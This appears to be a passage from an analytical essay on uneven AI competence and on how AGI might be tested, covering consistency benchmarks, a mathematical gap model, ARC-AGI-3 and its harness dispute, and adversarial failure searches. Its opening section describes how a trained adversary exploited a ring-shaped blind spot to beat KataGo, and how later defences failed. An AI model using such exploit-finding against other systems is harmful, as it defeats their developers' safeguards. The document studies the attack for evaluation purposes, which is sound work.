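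The adversary played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring trick from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. In games that the adversary won, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of its games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training new adversaries against each.

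| Defence | Positions examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| A new program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a plainer account of the same work, reports that the adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The adversary that won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defence won only 4% when that program examined 4,096 positions, although a different adversary won 42% when it examined 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also found that blocking a known attack was easy, but the programs did not learn a general defence.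 Most of the new attacks still used rings, in slightly different shapes that people find no harder to deal with. One used no rings and instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, winning 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

A Go rating is an average over games against opponents who are trying to play well. It predicts results in similar games but gives little information about positions that good players never create. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses. The "Levels of AGI" grid defines Superhuman as better than every person. KataGo met that standard in ordinary play, even though a person who exploited its weaknesses could beat it almost whenever they wanted.

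This is evidence about a program facing an opponent who has studied it. It doesn't show how often people who aren't trying to cause a failure would run into one, and most requests to an AI assistant come from such people.

### Simple tasks that models usually pass

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured how consistently models do easy things. They wrote 136 families of prompts, each with an original and three variants that change names, wording or layout but need the same skill. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers gave each model six tries at every prompt and calculated how often it would get 16 tries right in a row, four for each prompt in a family.

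The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries and got all 16 tries right for 92.4% of families. If each try had carried an independent 2.2% risk of failure, it would have got all 16 right for only about 70% of families. It did better because its failures were concentrated on a few prompts.

Subtracting the published scores from one another separates persistent failures from occasional ones.

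| Model | Right on a single try | Wrong on all four tries | Right on some of four tries, wrong on others | All 16 tries right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 10.1% | 9.2% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 9.1% | 15.1% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 8.1% | 10.2% | 56.8% |

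Newer models fail less, but some kinds of failure have declined more than others. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI nearly eliminated occasional failures, while persistent ones stayed at about 2%. A tester who runs every task several times would catch GPT-6 Astra's occasional failures. Finding the remaining failures in GPT-6.2 Astra requires new prompts, because repeating a prompt that the model passes will nearly always produce another pass.

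Some persistent failures resemble KataGo's. In 8% of the wrong answers, models missed a detail that Kelly and colleagues had changed in a familiar question and answered the original version instead. For example, they gave the textbook solution to a riddle after the change had made that solution wrong.

These figures overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in an earlier group had got it wrong. They also had four people try each original prompt. On the prompts in the final set, those people were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the single-try accuracy of the leading models. Even 90.8% overstates human accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues had removed prompts that fewer than three of the four people solved. Before the removal, the figure was 80.3%. Nobody asked people to try each prompt 16 times,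 so there is no human score to compare with the 92.4%.

GPT-6.2 Astra makes fewer mistakes than people on easy tasks, but it fails on different ones. People were least accurate on mathematical, rule-following and reasoning prompts and most accurate on visual ones, and the order was reversed for models. Astra would pass a test that compared its average accuracy with the median person's, but the result would not show the mistakes that people find strangest.

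Consistency is much rarer on difficult work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave seven models programming tasks written by experts and ran each task five times. Of 699 model-task pairs, only 26 earned full credit on every run.

### Failures that depend on the conditions

Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% on the active-observation tasks when it had to answer from the picture alone. When Zhang and colleagues let it write and run image-processing code, it scored 50.6%. It took about 14 minutes per picture, compared with half a minute for a person, and still could not count tangled loops. Whether Fable 5 counts as able to do these tasks therefore depends on the tools and time that testers allow, much as Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness.

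Failures also depend on how much reasoning the model does, which customers often reduce to save money. At high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 tries right on 97.5% of Kelly and colleagues' mathematical and rule-following families. At low effort, the figure dropped to 55.1%. Its score on visual families fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A developer who tests a model at the highest setting and sells it at a lower one could be selling a system with many failures that the test didn't show.

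*Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 77.8% on 16 simulated robot tasks that require memory, below the human average of 90.5%. After the researchers applied corrections to seven of the tasks, the model's average rose to 94.6%, above the human average. Its score on one task rose from 28% to 100%. The researchers tailored each correction to a task on which the model was doing badly. A new task would not yet have such a correction, so 77.8% is probably the better guide to the model's performance outside the test.

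The length of a test can also affect which failures appear. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour Minecraft test in which Astra got further than any other AI system but stalled for hours after an explosion. A one-hour test might never have shown that stall.

### How a good average can hide local failures

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a January 2026 paper by the economist Joshua Gans, gives a mathematical account of how such failures can coexist with high average scores. Gans places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer changes irregularly along the line, so neighbouring tasks can have noticeably different answers. An AI system has the right answer at scattered points and estimates everything in between.

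For a task at position x between known points a and b, the expected squared error of the best estimate is

(x − a)(b − x)/(b − a).

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Its average over a gap of length L is L/6, so longer gaps have larger errors. A system can therefore be excellent on one task and poor on a similar one, depending on where its knowledge lies.

Gans illustrates the effect on users with a bridge whose planks rest on pylons, alternating between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The planks of the long spans sag dangerously. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span under their feet is

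0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

This is an example of the inspection paradox. A long gap contains more tasks than a short one, so a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap. If the known points lie at random with density λ, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a random task averages 2/λ. The expected error for users is then 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average gap.

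In this model, more training adds known points. Doubling their density shortens the spans between them from 2 and 8 metres to 1 and 4. Every error shrinks, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Gans argues that this is why surprising failures can persist while benchmark scores rise.

The doubling depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that evaluators average over gaps. A tester who instead draws tasks at random from those that users bring already counts long gaps in proportion to their length, so there is no hidden doubling. A benchmark would mislead in the way Gans describes if its tasks came mostly from well-covered areas, which is plausible when developers train on similar material. The second assumption is that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, but common requests probably have more training data behind them. If 90% of the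 traffic were on the 2-metre spans, the average span beneath a user would be only 2.6 metres, well below the engineer's figure of 5. So users with ordinary requests may meet fewer errors than the average suggests, and users with unusual requests may meet many more.

The evidence is also mixed on whether models stay uneven as they scale up. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) counted how many distinct ideas models could produce for each of 155 scientific questions, and found that stronger models varied more from question to question. But the count has no upper limit, so its spread would tend to grow with its average anyway. The study also used older models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Kelly and colleagues' results, where scores do have an upper limit, newer models were more even as well as more accurate.

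### Uneven competence in a network with known steps

Gans attributes every failure to missing knowledge. This is hard to check in a large language model because nobody knows which intermediate steps a task requires or whether the model carries them out. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (October 2026), Tsiokos avoided the problem by using an artificial task whose steps are known exactly.

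In each round, a small neural network receives a board with four weights placed in five slots. The total in slot 1 counts as low, middling or high. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The network forecasts the chances that the next board will be low, middling or high. These are 50%, 25% and 25% when the switch is off, and 25%, 25% and 50% when it is on. Tsiokos trained the networks only on the forecast, not on adding up the slots.

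Their average error was less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set for a pass. But on sequences he built to test their memory of the switch, the worst forecasts were off by 25 percentage points. That is the full difference between the correct forecasts for the two switch positions, so an error this large is like having the switch in the wrong position.

For a later set of three networks, he checked all 24,435 possible boards. Between them, the networks put 473 boards in the wrong category. Of these, 433 had a slot 1 total within one unit of a category boundary, though less than 4% of all possible boards do.

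The experiment also suggests why. The networks had learned the total for slot 1, which Tsiokos could read from their internal activity on 97–98% of boards. The other totals, which the forecast never needs, were mostly harder to read. Even a network that computed the totals well did not always use them. When Tsiokos fed the computed totals directly into the forecast, misreadings fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17. When he supplied perfect totals, networks made at most two misreadings if each possible value had a separate input, but between 10 and 317 if the totals were given as plain numbers. The training examples were identical in these comparisons, so gaps in coverage cannot be the whole explanation.

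Tsiokos found no identifiable cause for 19 of the 42 badly forecast sequences he diagnosed. He trained three networks for each condition, each with only about 40,000 adjustable values, and leaves open whether large models fail for the same reasons.

### Whether failures cluster

If failures cluster, testers can look for them where they have found others. The evidence for broad clusters is strong. Kelly and colleagues had an AI model sort 5,552 wrong answers from 18 models by cause, and 73% were errors in perceiving a picture, mostly mistakes about position or direction (31%) and miscounts (23%). A second AI model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), ten models together solved 142 of 157 tasks in simulated environments, and eight of the 15 tasks that none of them solved involved sitting down.

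Testers can sometimes find quite precisely where a model's accuracy drops. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) had models count dots and measured how many each could count before its accuracy fell below 80%. The limit was 3 dots for Grok 4.20, 7 for GPT-5 mini and 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Grok 4.20 would fail a five-dot test and the other two would pass, but testers couldn't infer the next model's limit from either result.

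Within a cluster, individual failures are much harder to predict. When one of the 12 best models failed in one of Kelly and colleagues' four-prompt families, it usually failed just one prompt and solved the other three on every try. A tester who had tried only one of the four would probably have missed the problem. On the expert programming tasks, the scores of the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.42. They differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and Astra on six.

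Human intuition about difficulty doesn't help predict where models will fail, and may mislead testers. Across 19 of Kelly and colleagues' categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worst in the categories people found easiest. Other models' failures are a better guide. In prompt families where at least three models failed, the most-failed prompt accounted for 61% of the failed tries on average, compared with the 43% expected by chance. In one family, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant. Testers could therefore start with prompts that other models have failed, though they would still miss failures unique to the new model.

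*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists broader areas where people still had an advantage in mid-2026: real novelty, self-knowledge, learning from few examples, physical action, and long tasks that require high reliability. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus likewise predicted trouble with open-ended tasks and the best results where answers can be checked. If both are right, many remaining failures are in the areas that are hardest to grade, so testers could choose the right task and still miss the failure.

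## Searching for failures on purpose

Evaluators could replace the fixed pass mark with a search for failures, and declare a system general when determined people can no longer find an ordinary task that it fails. This doesn't require a complete list of tasks. But the verdict depends on how good the search was, so someone has to decide who looks for failures, what access they get and when they may stop.

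### Proposals by Legg, Chollet and Ng

Legg described a two-stage test in his 2023 interview with Patel. A system would first have to match human performance on a very broad suite of cognitive tests. People would then deliberately look for things that humans can clearly and typically do but the machine cannot. If they found nothing after some effort, Legg would conclude that "we're probably there" and call the system an AGI "for all practical purposes", though he accepted that a gap might still exist. No search was necessary in 2023 because Legg could already name two gaps, understanding streaming video and remembering specific events, that benchmarks for language models did not measure.

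Morris and colleagues also want testers to keep adding tasks to their living benchmark, but Legg makes the search for failures a separate stage. By December 2025 he had made that stage more demanding. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, teams would search for months with access to every detail of the system. If they found no failures, the system would be a "minimal AGI", able to do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Legg reserves "full AGI" for systems that cover the whole range of human thought, including feats such as developing new scientific theories.

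Chollet proposed a related criterion in December 2024, writing that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a method of building a test that is easy for people and hard for AI, waiting for AI to catch up, and then building another. The criterion follows from Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in learning. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that he and Mike Knoop founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. A new puzzle that people learn quickly and a machine does not is therefore direct evidence that the machine falls short of this definition.

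In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposes leaving the search for failures to a judge, who would design several days of work on a computer with internet access without revealing it in advance. The judge might train the system as a call-centre operator, for example, then have it take calls and give it feedback. The system passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person. Ng distrusts published test sets because developers end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. His format would also expose a system that forgets what it learned a couple of days earlier.

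Success at one job would be weak evidence of breadth, though. If judges drew jobs at random and a system passed ten in a row, it might still fail about 26% of jobs, by the formula behind the rule of three. Ng does not say how many jobs or judges the test needs. He also sets a higher bar than Legg, because he compares the system with a skilled professional, while Legg requires only what people can typically do.

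### What a failed search proves

How reassuring it is to find nothing depends on how likely the searchers were to find a gap if there was one. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the system has a gap, and let d be the probability that the search would find it. If the searchers never report a gap that isn't there, Bayes' rule gives

P(gap, given that they found nothing) = p(1 − d)/[p(1 − d) + 1 − p].

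Suppose p, the probability that a gap exists, is 0.5. If a search that would find an existing gap 80% of the time finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.1/0.6, or 17%. If the search would find the gap only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to 0.35/0.85, or 41%.

| Chance that the search would find a gap | Probability of a gap afterwards, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
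| 30% | 41% | 86% |
| 80% | 17% | 64% |
| 95% | 5% | 31% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

Two people can agree that a search was excellent and still disagree about whether the system is an AGI if they started with different probabilities that it had a hidden failure. For the systems of 2026, 90% seems a fairer starting point than 50%, because researchers kept finding simple tasks that the best models failed.

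Testers could estimate the chance that a search finds an existing gap by training copies of a model to be bad at particular ordinary tasks, then counting how many of these planted weaknesses the searchers discover. If they found 16 of 20, the estimate would be 80%, with a Wilson interval from 58% to 92%. If the probability of a gap was 50% before the real search, and that search found nothing, the probability would fall to between 7% and 29%. Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than natural ones, in which case the 80% estimate would be too high.

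More searches help only if they look in different places. If five teams search independently and each has a 30% chance of finding a gap, there is an 83% chance that at least one will find it. But if all five try the same sort of written riddle, they might do no better than one team. People played the Go program KataGo for years without exposing the weakness that Wang and colleagues found by training an adversary against it, so trying a new method can be more useful than adding another team.

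Searchers also can't estimate how common failures are, because they choose tasks that they expect the system to fail. A random sample of tasks gives a better estimate.

### Who searches, and when they may stop

A developer's staff have the best access to a system but a commercial reason to end the search for failures early, while critics, who have a reason to keep searching, often get access only when the product goes on sale. Marcus complained that enthusiasts got an advance look at Astra and skeptics did not. Legg's 2025 version needs the developer's cooperation because outsiders cannot otherwise inspect every detail of a commercial model. For the result to be credible, outsiders would also need permission to publish what they found.

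Another problem is that powerful searches turn up very strange failures, such as KataGo's. Legg's test excludes these by counting only failures on tasks that people can "clearly, typically" do. But for each proposed failure, someone has to check this by giving the task to ordinary people, and decide how many of them must succeed.

Chollet's criterion has no clear stopping point, because nobody can prove that a suitable task is impossible to invent, only that recent attempts have failed. Legg at least mentions a period of months. If a gap had a 30% chance of coming to light in each month of searching, six months would reveal it 88% of the time. If those six months revealed nothing, a starting probability of 50% that a gap exists would fall to about 11%. This calculation assumes that the searchers have new ideas every month, and a time limit alone doesn't make them work hard.

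Testers could better estimate how many failures remain by comparing what two teams find, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by trapping twice. Suppose one team finds 12 failures and another finds 10, with six in common. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so its 10 are probably about half of the total, which would be around 20. Together the teams have found 16, leaving about four. But if both teams have the same blind spots, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of what remains too low.

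Legg wanted to be sure that a system "didn't have a gap", so under his test one confirmed failure at an ordinary task would be enough to reject it. Morris and colleagues would require several failures. If the developer repairs a failure, the search has to begin again, because KataGo was still open to new attacks after it was repaired.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC Prize has carried out a search of this kind in public. The first two versions of its benchmark, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, use static grids. The test taker sees a few examples of how a pattern changes from one grid to another and must apply the same change to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games instead. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how the games work.

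A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things, then plan a way to win. The first level is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that players could not rely on cultural knowledge. They made 25 games public, kept 55 semi-private for testing commercial models, and reserved another 55 for a competition.

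The score depends on how efficiently a system learns. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a actions, its score for that level is

(h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above full marks. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Only actions in the game count, so a system can think for as long as it likes between moves.

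### How hard the games are for people

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public in San Francisco. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 people and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dataset of 458 people. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

That is what ARC Prize means when it calls the games 100% solvable by humans. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) shortened this to "Humans score 100%", beside a figure of 0.26% for leading AI systems. Most people do much worse than 100%. In ARC Prize's published results for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of the games, fewer than half of the players finished, and in the one labelled bp35, only two of 14 did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our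 scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

A system that failed bp35 would have failed a game that most people also failed, which is not the kind of failure Legg had in mind. But the launch results in March 2026 still showed a real gap between AI systems and people. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and a score that low can't come from failing only the games that people find hard.

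### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The gap closed quickly. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record of 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* scored the model under two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *Results* lists later scores.

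| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.4% | not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | not stated |
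| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

The results page doesn't name the harness used for any score. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%. Astra came close to that score only with the Provider Adapter, so the page evidently shows the better of the two results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also came from an adapter. The other November scores probably did too, but without labels, readers can't safely compare them with Astra's 62.7%.

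Purpose-built systems also improved. Tufa Labs won a preview competition in 2025 with 12.58% and, according to Faisal, the 2026 competition with 72.56%. The two competitions used different games, and success by a system built to play ARC games is weak evidence of general intelligence. But the result shows that systems other than commercial models can learn these games.

### The dispute over harnesses

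OpenAI objected to the official harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI already used both settings in its own products.

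ARC Prize replied that it used a standard set-up to compare models fairly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It also had evidence that a harness can hide a lack of general ability. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness that researchers at Duke University built while working with three of the games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but the model scored 0% on the game bp35 with or without it. The paper concludes that the human ingenuity built into the harness did not carry over reliably to unfamiliar games.

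That is a good argument against a harness designed for particular games, but a weaker one against letting a model remember its own thoughts. The people in San Francisco could remember their plans from one key press to the next, so the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. The Standard harness is still useful because it gives every company's model the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with it. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

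Astra's results suggest that the Standard harness largely tests how well a model writes notes to itself. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning was set to "none", and between 98.0% and 99.9% at the other settings. In the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though the two models had used different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. But the headline goes too far, because Sol reached only 38.3% when OpenAI preserved its reasoning in much the same way, so most of the difference between that score and 99.9% probably comes from the model. This comparison is rough because Sol played the public games and Astra the semi-private ones. ARC Prize describes the public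 set as the easier of the two in its technical paper but as the harder in its current testing policy.

The argument also shows how hard it is to interpret a failure. ARC Prize designed the games to test reasoning and ruled out perception as the obstacle. OpenAI blamed lost memory. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning in these games. All three explanations could be partly right, but a developer who fixes the wrong ability will leave the same weakness in other tasks.

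### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI

By ARC Prize's measure, Astra had caught up with people. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

Whether a system meets a definition that requires learning "as efficiently as a human" depends on whether testers count actions or money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

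ARC Prize had said at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". If an AGI can learn any skill that people can, a system that cannot learn simple games isn't an AGI, but one that learns them may still be unable to learn other skills. After testing Astra, ARC Prize explained that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike much of the real world. TNW reports that Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

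In terms of the earlier formula, ARC-AGI-3 might have a good chance of exposing a model that is weak at exploring new rules, but it has almost no chance of exposing one that can't count objects in a photograph, because it contains no photographs. In November, Astra and other leading models still did badly at counting on HumanSightBench. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also noted that users were reporting failures when the model reached 100%. The visual tests are better evidence than those reports, and they mean that Chollet's criterion had not been met, regardless of the ARC-AGI-3 score.

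### Does replacing a test move the goalposts?

Each time AI systems pass an ARC test, ARC Prize produces another, so a critic could reasonably ask whether any result would ever satisfy it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* noted in July that ARC-AGI-4 was already in preparation, and asked whether the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 would end up as a historical footnote. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the remaining gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target".

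Chollet and colleagues can reply that they have kept the same criterion and changed only the tests, because a search for failures has to keep trying new tasks. The history of the series supports them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported in December 2024 that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with far more computing power. It also warned that o3 still failed some very easy tasks and might score below 30% on the next version. When ARC-AGI-2 appeared, o3 scored about 3% and the average person 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The o3 that OpenAI released was not the same as the preview, so its scores on the two tests are not exactly comparable. Even so, anyone who had declared o3 generally intelligent because of the first test would have missed how far it fell short of the average person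 on the second.

Old tests also become less informative as developers gather data that resembles them. Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour names in its reasoning even though the prompt contained only numbers. They took this as strong evidence that ARC material was well represented in its training.

Still, the new tests are not simply more of the same. They take people longer, and more people fail them.

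| Version | Released | Typical time for a person | Human success | An AI system scored at least 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 30 seconds per task | 97% and 98% (two people) | December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 5 minutes per task | 60% on average | by June 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 8 minutes per finished game | 42% of attempts at public games | September 2026 |

The downward trend in the success figures is only suggestive, because the figures measure different things. But it is what we would expect if abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI were running out. The first version lasted five years before a system reached 85%, and the third lasted less than six months. For this kind of puzzle, Chollet's criterion may be close to being met. Better examples were easy to find among other kinds of task, such as Zhang and colleagues' visual tasks,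 on which people far outscored every model tested.

Some of ARC Prize's changes favored AI systems. In April 2026 it lowered the human baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player. In September it added the Provider Adapter results, which raised Astra's best reported score by 37 points. These changes don't fit the idea that ARC Prize alters the rules only to keep AI systems from passing.

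The charge would be fair if the next test no longer had to be easy for ordinary people. ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system uses each improvement to itself to make further ones. Both are important to measure, but most people have never made a major invention, and nobody can redesign their own brain. A system that failed such a test might still qualify as a minimal AGI in Legg's terms, even if it fell short of full AGI.

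People who search for failures could address much of the suspicion by announcing in advance which test harness they will use, when they will stop searching, and how many untrained people must succeed at a task before a machine's failure counts. ARC Prize set a minimum of two human successes in about ten attempts, but that is too low to show that people can typically do a task.

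## When a failure is too rare or specialised to matter

When a search finds a failure, someone has to decide whether it counts. Morris and colleagues expect that once a system passes most of a broad benchmark, its remaining failures will be too specialised or atypical to matter in practice. That seems right for a system that gets the metre of Old Norse poetry wrong, but overlooking an unusual form of heart attack is also a specialised and atypical failure, and it does seem to matter.

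### Rare, specialised, atypical and harmless

A failure is rare if a small share of requests trigger it. It is specialised if the task needs training that few people have, and atypical if the input looks unlike the usual examples of its kind. It is harmless if it does little damage. A failure can have any of these properties without the others.

| Failure | Rare | Specialised | Atypical | Harmless |
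|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives wrong first aid for a choking baby | yes | no | no | no |
| Misreads ordinary heart tracings in a hospital | no | yes | no | no |
| Misreads a shopping list written in a spiral | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Leaves stray commas in everyday emails | no | no | no | yes |
| Gets the metre of Old Norse poetry wrong | yes | yes | no | yes |

Atypical requests can be common as a group. If 12% of requests are each the only one of their kind, as in the earlier example, a system that fails on unfamiliar requests might fail 12% of the time, even though no kind of failure occurs more than once.

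A failure's practical importance depends on how often it happens and how much damage it does. Calling it "specialised" or "atypical" specifies neither. Over a million uses, an error that occurs one time in ten and costs a cent each time adds up to $1,000, while a failure that occurs only once but costs $1 million does a thousand times as much damage.

Morris and colleagues may mean only that some failures are too specialised to matter, which is true but doesn't help anyone decide when a system's remaining failures are all of that kind. Or they may be predicting that a system which passes most of a broad benchmark will have only such failures left. Evidence from 2026 gives some reason to doubt that prediction. In November the best models were still bad at counting objects in a picture, which is neither a specialised nor an atypical task. Defenders can reply that nobody has yet shown a model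 passing most of a benchmark as broad as the one Morris and colleagues had in mind.

### The argument from human gaps

People are considered intelligent even though they fail at many cognitive tasks. Some argue that gaps in ability should therefore not disqualify a machine either.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig used a version of this reasoning in 2023. They argued that generality is the key property of an AGI, and that language models already had it because they could discuss many topics, work in several languages and pick up tasks from a few examples. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but still general-purpose. In 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no human has either, and that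 current AI systems qualify by any reasonable standard.

The argument works well for colour blindness. About one man in twelve of northern European descent has trouble telling some colours apart, usually reds and greens. This affects few tasks, and he can do most of those another way, for example by remembering that the red traffic light is at the top. Nobody would say he lacks general intelligence, so it would be odd to say it of a machine with the same weakness.

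The case of Henry Molaison (H.M.) is harder. In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of his brain, including much of the hippocampus on both sides, to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards, Molaison could hold a conversation and do crosswords, and he scored above average on intelligence tests, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. He got better over several days at tracing a star in a mirror, yet each time he did not remember having practised.

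Molaison was plainly intelligent, but he could not live on his own because so many ordinary tasks depend on remembering what happened an hour ago. If an AGI is a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, a machine with the same memory impairment would not be one. The argument from human gaps leaves out this difference between being intelligent and being able to do those tasks. It uses the fact that people with gaps are called intelligent, which may just mean that they reason and understand well, to support a claim about the range of tasks a machine can do.

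A third case is a concert pianist who cannot read a contract or use a spreadsheet. Most people would excuse this because the pianist has never needed to learn. They would react differently if the pianist tried for months and could learn nothing except music. This distinction is close to Chollet's view that intelligence lies in acquiring skills. It suggests excusing a machine for lacking a skill it can learn when taught, and being much less forgiving if it makes the same mistake after every lesson.

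### Why a machine's gaps can cause more trouble

Critics of the argument reply that human gaps are familiar. Employers know that a good lawyer may be bad at accounting, and railways test drivers for colour blindness. Few people would think to check whether an AI system that is brilliant at mathematics can count the chairs in a photograph. This problem may fade as people get used to AI systems, especially if developers publish what their models do badly. But each new model can have different weaknesses, so users may have to keep learning.

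People also often notice their own gaps. Molaison knew that his memory was poor, and a lawyer who doesn't understand a balance sheet can call an accountant. But the chemist John Dalton, who wrote one of the first scientific accounts of colour blindness, didn't realise he had it until he was in his twenties.

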